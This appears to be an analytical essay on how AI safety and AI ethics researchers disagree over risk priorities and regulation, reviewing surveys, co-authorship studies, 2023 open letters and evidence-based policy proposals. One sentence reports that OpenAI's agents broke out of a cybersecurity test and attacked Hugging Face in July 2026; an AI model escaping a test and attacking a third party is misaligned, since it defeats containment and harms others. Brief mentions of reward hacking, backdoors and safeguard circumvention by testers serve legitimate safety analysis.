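# Division among AI researchers over risk and policy, and whether shared evidence can reduce it

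## What the AI research community is divided about

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about the technology's risks and about what governments should do. This matters because governments ask them for advice on funding, access to new models and law. The disagreement became fully public in 2023, soon after companies began to offer general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how to evaluate such systems, describes arguments that spread from conferences to social media and public wagers and sometimes turned personal. In September 2024, during the dispute over the California AI safety bill SB 1047, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, called the community "heavily fragmented" and recommended collaborative research as a remedy.

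AI researchers disagree about priorities (which risks deserve money, attention and law) and about regulation (how much law today's evidence can justify). People often treat these two disputes as one.

### The dispute over priorities

The two research communities in the dispute over priorities are called AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety researchers mainly study loss of control, dangerous capabilities and catastrophic misuse of AI systems, while AI ethics researchers mainly study fairness, accountability and the harms AI systems already do to people. The labels are rough. Johnson notes that researchers contest them, and that work on "alignment" (making AI systems act on human values) sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two.

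AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers start with systems already in use and ask whose interests they serve, what biases their data contain and who is responsible for the harm they cause. Roytburg and Miller write that a safety researcher tends to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while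 an ethics researcher tends to see a social system reproducing old inequities at scale.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Facial recognition, racial disparity and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) appeared almost only in the safety papers. The fields share some problems, such as how to find out the way an AI system reaches its outputs, but an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may want a way to monitor and control the system.

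Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics are fighting over scarce resources, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding among them. Roytburg and Miller single out two arguments that keep the fields divided. Critics of AI safety make the distraction argument, that a focus on unlikely but enormous future disasters draws talent and money away from harms that people, often from marginalised groups, suffer now. Critics of AI ethics make the scoping argument, that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but still give an engineer nothing definite to build.

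The scoping argument concerns whether a remedy is practicable, so someone can accept it and still agree that the harm is real and urgent. The distraction argument depends partly on the claim that attention to one set of risks reduces the budget for the other, which someone could in principle check. But some people who make this argument also hold that the future disasters are imaginary, in which case even a generous budget for both would be a mistake.

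### The dispute over regulation

Advocates of precaution hold that governments should act against a grave threat before scientists have settled how likely it is, an idea known in law as the *precautionary principle*. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for an international duty to regulate AI, traces the principle from its origins in environmental protection to public health and dangerous technologies. By this reasoning, scientific uncertainty about whether AI could cause extinction could trigger the principle. Opponents of regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait, so the two sides can agree that experts are uncertain and still disagree about policy.

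Those who favour restraint in regulation warn against acting on a poor understanding, since a bad rule can outlast the reasons for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

Much of the disagreement is about the *evidentiary standard*, or how strong the evidence of a risk must be to justify a given policy. Suppose a legislature is considering one law that would require AI companies to publish their safety test results and another that would forbid them to release certain models. A legislator might vote for the publication rule on reasonable suspicion, since it would burden companies little, but want much stronger evidence before voting for the ban. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based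 AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and argue that regulation should aim first to help people find and study the risks.

Researchers also disagree about what may count towards the standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. So two people may both demand strong evidence and still disagree about whether a simulated disaster is evidence of anything. One can infer very little about a person's position from their support for evidence in general. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) records that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation, one of them Joe Biden's, both directed federal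 agencies to base their decisions on evidence.

### The open letters of 2023

Four public texts from 2023 shaped these disputes. The earliest, dated 22 March, was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and the letter required developers to meet it. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research.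 The institute eventually listed 31,810 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Elon Musk.

The first work in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" and to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, in a reply published on 31 March by Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They thought the letter had overlooked the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing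 their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The four instead wanted binding law that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected by AI systems to have a say, such as migrants at digitally policed borders and the workers who filter disturbing outputs.

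On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show one another how many shared it. It did not call for a pause, licensing or any other measure. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatures on the day. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as well as the heads of companies building the systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

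Later in the year the argument moved to open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are available for others to download, run and alter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer cannot take the weights back once they are released, and cannot easily see what users do with them. Some researchers thought this made open models useful to criminals. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* argued instead that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called for investment in open source and open science, saying this would support independent research, help regulators monitor large systems and let new firms enter the market. It also warned that rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

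That letter drew 1,821 signatures. Signers included Yann LeCun of Meta, Andrew Ng of the AI Fund, Arthur Mensch of the model developer Mistral and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm a16z. Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in facial analysis, also signed, as did Abeba Birhane, Deborah Raji and Amba Kak, all critics of the harm AI companies do now.

### Why the two disputes do not line up

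Contrary to a common shorthand, support for strict AI law extends beyond safety researchers. Gebru and Bender, who put present harms first, asked for it too. Bengio and Russell called for a moratorium two months before they signed the extinction statement. They disagreed with Gebru and Bender about why companies needed restraining, but both groups wanted watermarks or similar marks to identify synthetic media, and both wanted developers held responsible for harm. Gebru and Bender acknowledged the overlap on watermarks, which "Stochastic Parrots" had proposed in 2021.

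A person can also worry about extinction and want strong evidence before supporting strong laws. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the extinction statement and then joined the September 2024 call for a high standard of evidence. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both the extinction statement and Mozilla's letter for openness. Emad Mostaque signed the extinction statement and the pause letter while running Stability AI, the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion.

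Some people declined to choose between present and future harms. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which critics had recently accused of ignoring present harms, joined the youth group Encode Justice in asking for three US policies to address current and future harms together. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement and later worked with Gyevnár to study problems that safety and ethics researchers might solve together.

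Signatures are crude evidence because people sign texts they mostly, but not fully, agree with. Mozilla's signatories wrote that they differed on how to manage and release open models. Still, enough people signed across these divides to rule out a single spectrum with safety and regulation at one end and ethics and freedom at the other. A finding that resolved someone's doubts about priorities could leave their view of regulation unchanged.

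### What working on evidence involves

Researchers who hope to narrow these disputes rely on a few tools. The most basic is the *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, before releasing new models in 2025, several companies tested whether the models could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that the testers could not rule this out and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

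*Marginal risk* is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poison that an ordinary web search also turns up, its marginal risk is small, however alarming the instructions look. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse that people feared from open models and found that past studies mostly had not made this comparison clearly. They thought this helped explain why the debate had been so bitter, because researchers had been analysing different parts of the problem on different assumptions.

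That diagnosis gives some hope that shared evidence can help, since researchers can collect the missing measurements. Progress has been slow, though. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluators still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Even a good comparison at release cannot settle how risky an open model is, because users can later retrain it and remove its protections. The result also depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues count closed models among the existing tools, so by their measure an open model that only matches a dangerous closed one adds little risk, which may not reassure people worried about the total danger.

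A *scientific assessment* is a report in which appointed experts bring together separate studies and summarise the evidence for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* is the obvious example. Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advise on it. Its writers make no specific policy recommendations, but they have to decide which risks to cover, so they face a version of the dispute over priorities before they weigh any studies. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy and copyright, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves those three subjects to other bodies.

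Shared evidence might affect the two disputes differently. If evaluators agreed on how much a model helps an attacker, people arguing about a rule for releasing it would at least be arguing about the same quantity. The choice between spending a grant on research into wrongful arrests and spending it on research into loss of control depends partly on facts, such as how likely each harm is, but also on a judgment about which harm matters more, which no test of a model measures. The question to be answered is whether researchers and policymakers who work through the evidence together come any closer on priorities or regulation.

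## How deep the division runs

Researchers have measured the division with surveys and publication records. The surveys collect opinions from AI researchers in general, many of whom work in neither AI safety nor AI ethics. The publication studies cover only those two fields and count how often their members write papers together or discuss each other's work.

### Asking researchers for a probability

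AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey included a question about the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers.

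The wording of the question made little difference to the median answer, which was 5% or 10% in every case. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group randomly gave each respondent one of three versions, including one limited to the next hundred years, and also asked everyone about "extremely bad" outcomes in general. Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

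AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian financial press, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Only 51% of respondents across the three versions gave 10% or more, so a slightly larger share of low answers would have pulled the median back below 10%.

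About half of the respondents put the chance below one in ten, while 26% put it at one in four or higher. They also split almost evenly when AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. These answers don't directly show which laws respondents would support, since someone who wants slower progress may still distrust governments to bring it about.

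### Who answers the survey

Some of the people AI Impacts invited objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Her objection matters most here because a sample that leaves out those conferences probably underrepresents one side of the dispute over priorities.

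A more common suspicion is that people who fear extinction are more willing to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those invited took part in 2023. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and found the same median as in the full sample, 5%. This is good evidence that the overall median was not produced by the respondents most worried about extinction.

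Some respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject, yet they gave a probability when asked. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. AI Impacts accepts that the numbers are rough guesses, but argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The results are much stronger evidence that some people in the field worry about extinction than they are for any particular estimate of the danger.

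Selection can greatly distort survey results when nothing is done to limit it. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event on AI and extinction, gave a median answer of around 50% before the event began. AI Impacts has a far better sample, but its response rate fell to 10% in 2024. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits.

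### Asking researchers for one worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a different question and got an apparently contrary answer (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints to take a survey. Of the 7,595 surveys started, 5,318 were completed, and the team analysed 4,260 of those. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but the responses it analysed amount to about 4% of the invitations.

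The survey asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

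That 3.4% depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. Karanam, the team's main coder, published the full list in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* It has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. Merging categories also raises the share of worries about how people use AI. Karanam found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these worries still outnumber worries about advanced AI escaping control by at least two to one.

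With 51 categories, almost every worry looks like a minority concern, including bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%). If critics of AI safety take the small share for existential risk to mean that AI researchers reject the field's priorities, they would also have to conclude from the small share for bias that researchers reject the priorities of AI ethics.

### Why the two surveys give such different pictures

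Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and will almost certainly flood the internet with false information. AI Impacts, which asks how likely extinction is, would record the 10%. The UCL team, which asks for one worry, would probably record only "misinformation", because people name the worry that comes to mind first or troubles them most. So every AI researcher could give extinction a 10% chance without any of them naming it as their main worry.

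The 2024 AI Impacts survey also asked respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of powerful AI with badly set goals. Like UCL's respondents, they worried more often about misinformation than about uncontrolled AI. But they could express serious concern about several scenarios, and the share who did so about AI with badly set goals was far higher than UCL's 3.4%.

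*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a format between the two, asking 272 experts to pick from a list of 24 risks the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The result also fell between the two, with the experts' choices spread widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous AI capabilities. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

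O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts question treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that it conceals how diverse and uncertain their views are. The wording of forecasting questions can change the answers. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the corresponding date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists this sensitivity among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Answers to the extinction question have varied less, but in every version respondents are given a catastrophe and asked for its probability, so agreement among the versions cannot show whether respondents would have raised the catastrophe themselves.

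The open question has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out everything but each respondent's main concern. Its result doesn't mean that 97% of AI researchers dismiss the risk of extinction, nor does a median of 10% mean that most of them think about extinction much. The two surveys are compatible with a field in which many people take the danger seriously but few put it first.

Both surveys date from 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes how the public argument about risk intensified afterwards. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development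 of the most advanced systems. In 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace, but the questions differed and a poll this small has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so the difference is not good evidence that opinion has moved.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each person's papers in the collection.

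Roytburg and Miller's main result is that in 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belong to the same field. They use this share to measure *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. The share would have been about 50% if authors had chosen their collaborators without regard to field, because the two groups are similar in size. So authors do tend to stay within their own field, but there are two reasons to think that 83.1% exaggerates how strongly.

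The researchers' labels come from the same papers as their collaborations, so two people who write all their papers together automatically receive the same label, however broad their interests are. Some of the homophily is therefore a product of the method.

Roytburg and Miller limited their network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51.0% of these authors were mixed, meaning they had worked on both safety and ethics. Few papers were mixed, so many of these authors had presumably written one paper on safety and another on ethics. Yet the study's homophily figures, 73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers and 83.1% overall, are consistent with each other only if every author in the calculation belongs to one field or the other.

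Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they handled the mixed authors. They can hardly have excluded them, because homophily would then be 100%. Co-authors share a paper's keywords, so someone with only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has only ethics papers. Most likely, Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the nearer field. If so, the 83.1% figure describes a network in which about half the people have published on both sides of the supposed divide.

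Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics research depend on very few people. Two researchers who have never written together may still be connected through a chain of co-authors. They found that 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, or about 46 people.

But a few prolific people connect most research networks, whatever the subject. To account for this, Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors. The top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains between the two randomly labeled groups. The real division accounts for the remaining five percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference.

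The same comparison weakens Roytburg and Miller's claim that exchange between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few central individuals. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero with shuffled labels. The share of safety and ethics researchers who can reach each other within five steps is a better sign of separation. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, so the boundary between the fields removes about a fifth of the connections one would otherwise expect.

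### Who discusses whom

Researchers can take an interest in another field without writing papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore examined what people write about the other side. Their collection of 3,555 papers includes everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018, along with a roughly equal number of safety papers from academic venues, 35 research laboratories and individual researchers. They distinguish four modes of engagement:

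- *Radical confrontation* means trying to discredit the other field.
- *Disengagement* means refusing to deal with the substance of the disagreement.
- *Compartmentalized coexistence* means pursuing separate agendas side by side, with little more than a polite acknowledgement of the other field.
- *Critical bridging* means setting out the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

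Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by having GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how substantively a paper discussed the other field, and the integration score measured how far it combined ideas from both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. For example, a paper with high engagement and low integration counted as confrontational, and one with high scores on both counted as an attempt at bridging.

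The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengagement. Of the other 163, 72 were coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Confrontation was more common among ethics papers (1.48%, against 0.34% of safety papers), and bridging was more common among safety papers (2.14%, against 1.19%).

The classification is less reliable than these precise figures suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly weak. They then read the model's explanations wherever its scores differed from theirs and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of these changes may well have corrected real oversights,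 but the revised scores are no longer an independent check on the model.

They also checked only 100 randomly chosen papers from the more than 3,300 in the disengaged group. Even if they had found no mistakes, the true error rate could have been as high as 3%, which would add about 100 papers to the 163 that engage with the other field. More than nine papers in ten would still be disengaged, so the main finding would hold, but the split among the three rarer modes might change.

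A more serious problem is the word "disengagement". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but they measure it by low scores. Someone who writes a paper about backdoor attacks and does not mention racial disparity has probably not refused to discuss it, because the subject did not come up. The study also gives no equivalent figure for other neighbouring fields, so we cannot tell whether 95.4% is unusually high. In addition, 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers refer to the other field at least once, mostly in passing.

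Open hostility is rare in this literature. The 32 confrontational papers make up less than 1% of the total, which seems inconsistent with the bitterness of the public argument. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their collection may miss what happens on social media and on the online forums where AI safety researchers debate. People may quarrel there instead because their posts aren't peer reviewed.

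Papers that engage with the other field discuss values more often than those that don't. Work on moral reasoning appears in about 30% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, compared with about 10% of the disengaged ones. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. Both fields do discuss what safety evaluations can establish, which is promising for anyone who hopes that evidence will bring them together. Among the 163 papers, about three-quarters of those from each field address this question. This last analysis relied on another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and its results were not checked against independent human judgment.

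Counts of co-authors and citations can show who has had the chance to learn from whom, but they are poor evidence of disagreement, since co-authors may disagree about anything outside their paper and researchers who have never met may hold the same opinions. Neither publication study would detect the even split that AI Impacts found over the pace of AI development, and neither covers policymakers. The counts are also a poor test of whether collaborative research reduces disagreement, because homophily would fall if safety and ethics researchers wrote more papers together, whether or not they agreed more.

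## The view that shared evidence will narrow the division

The seventeen researchers who called the AI community "heavily fragmented" in September 2024 believed that evidence could bring its members closer together. Researchers already share some common ground, since most of those who answered the AI Impacts survey wanted more research on safety. If they disagree partly because nobody has taken the relevant measurements, taking them jointly should resolve part of the disagreement.

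### The September 2024 statement

Bommasani and colleagues thought fragmentation hindered the scientific consensus that good policy needs. They described people at one extreme who want strong regulation to prevent extreme risks and people at the other who want none because they fear it would inhibit innovation, and they offered an evidence-based approach as an alternative to both. This account describes the dispute over regulation much better than the dispute over priorities. It has no obvious place for Gebru and Bender, who wanted strict laws but did not share the fear of extinction.

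The seventeen asked that the evidence of a risk "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", a term they did not define. They worried that major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers did not understand the risks it was meant to address. But they did not ask governments to delay all action. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, a talk she gave a month later, Song (2024) said that voluntary reporting by AI developers was insufficient and that she wanted regulation to standardise it. She also thought that ad hoc regulation could itself split the community, and cited the heated debates over SB 1047 as an example.

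The statement has five priorities. Researchers should study a broad range of risks, from discrimination and scams to biological weapons and "extreme risks". Developers should disclose more about their models, and researchers should work out which models a disclosure rule ought to cover. Existing rules set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, and the seventeen saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers". Society needs early warning, through laboratory tests and reports of harm after release. It also needs defences, including better security for computer systems that people might use AI to attack.

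The remaining priority is to build trust and reduce fragmentation. The seventeen called for research groups that would include social scientists, lawyers, policymakers and companies, and for a trusted setting where people could debate and solve problems together. They seem to have hoped that people would more readily believe facts they had gathered jointly.

### Marginal risk as a common measure

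The seventeen recommended that studies of AI risk measure marginal risk. They took the method from Kapoor and colleagues, seven of whom also signed the statement. An analyst using it names the threat and the likely attacker, estimates how serious the threat is without the model, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds to the threat, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

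Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. The second misuse was making sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long done this with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts do it easily, some of the models ran on a phone, and victims had already suffered. The researchers therefore judged the marginal risk considerable, and they thought a good defence would be hard to find.

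These results give some support to the view that evidence can reduce disagreement. Someone who thinks open models are dangerous and someone who thinks they are safe would each have to concede one of the two cases.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, or deal with risks that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. The seventeen nevertheless recommended the method for a range of risks, including extreme ones. Search engines have never been able to escape their operators, so it is hard to see what the baseline for loss of control would be.

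### Agreeing on responses in advance

The most original part of the statement is its proposal for a blueprint that would match conditions that may arise in society with candidate policy responses. A condition might be a capability a model has shown or a documented harm. Bommasani and colleagues argued that people could make progress on how to respond even if they never agreed on how likely each condition was.

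Simple arithmetic shows why this might work. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost society *C*, and a dangerous capability would cause harm *H* if it arrived without the restriction in force. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive with probability *p* should support the restriction today only if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is ten times *C*, someone who puts the probability at 50% will support the restriction, and someone who puts it at 2% will oppose it.

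Now suppose the restriction takes effect only if tests find the capability. Society bears *C* only in that case, but it always bears a smaller amount, *t*, for the tests. This rule is worth having if *p* × (*H* − *C*) is greater than *t*. If *t* is a tenth of *C*, anyone who puts the probability above about 1.1%, including both people here, should support the rule. The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that the tests work in time and that both people accept the same *H* and *C*.

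The seventeen did not write any entries for the blueprint, so the following illustration uses an example from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published eleven days before the statement. Karnofsky helped develop the idea that AI companies should commit to particular safeguards if their models reach particular capabilities. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

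- *Condition:* A model can advise a malicious person without specialist knowledge so well that they would have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon.
- *Response:* The developer may release the model only in a form from which even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both may neither release the model nor keep it.
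- *Test:* Ideally, evaluators would give the model to one group of novices, give another group only search engines and textbooks, and compare how far each got. Nobody could safely run that experiment with a real weapon, so evaluators use harmless substitutes or, more often, question the model about chemistry and biology.

A model that does badly on the questions would probably make a poor adviser, but one that does well might still be unable to guide a novice through the practical work. A good score therefore shows only that the capability may be near. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect before a model clearly has the capability.

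Someone who expects the capability next year can accept this entry because it offers protection soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive can accept the entry because it would require little more than testing. A commentary in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called such an approach "worldview-agnostic" and noted that the blueprint closely resembled Karnofsky's commitments.

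This advantage disappears once a condition has already come true. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models were already adding considerably to the production of sexual images without consent seven months before the statement. Agreeing on a response to that harm would mean agreeing on a law to pass now, with all the usual reasons to disagree. Karnofsky adds that if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents. Much of what AI ethics researchers study is of this kind, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. The blueprint is therefore more useful to people who disagree about regulating future catastrophes than to people who disagree about whether to put those catastrophes first.

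### From demanding evidence to producing it

In July 2025 all seventeen returned to the subject in a paper in *Science*, with three new co-authors who had also led or written *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The statement had emphasised the evidence that lawmakers should have before they act, while the new paper was mostly about how they could obtain it. Bommasani, the lead author, said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy could speed up the production of evidence and so avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

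The twenty wanted governments to encourage companies to have outsiders test their models before release, and to have both companies and testers publish the test conditions, such as how much time and access the testers had. They wanted large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. They also proposed a *safe harbor*, a legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. Researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether it will help a criminal, and under many companies' terms of service that can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

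The *Science* paper also distinguishes harms that AI already causes, such as scams and bias, from risks for which the evidence is still partial, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Experts make very different predictions about the partial cases, and the paper treats this disagreement as a reason for governments to gather more evidence. A legislator who read only the 2024 statement could have taken the same disagreement as a reason to wait. The demand for a high evidentiary standard does not reappear in the 2025 paper, and Bommasani acknowledged to Stanford HAI that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

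This makes the position considerably stronger, because AI companies hold much of the missing evidence, and a government that waited for it before requiring anything of them might wait indefinitely. But governments would have to pass some rules before the evidence is in, which people who oppose any new regulation have little reason to accept. The blueprint shrank to a few sentences near the end of the paper, which recommend future work on if-then protocols.

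### The quarrel over thresholds

People who agree that governments should respond to a dangerous capability still have to decide how much of it is too much and who will measure it. Agreeing on triggers may only move the dispute to these questions. SB 1047 split the community even though it was roughly the kind of conditional rule that was supposed to unite it. According to Transformer, the bill would have made companies write if-then commitments and keep to them, without dictating their content. Some people wanted the commitments to remain voluntary, and others wanted governments to write them.

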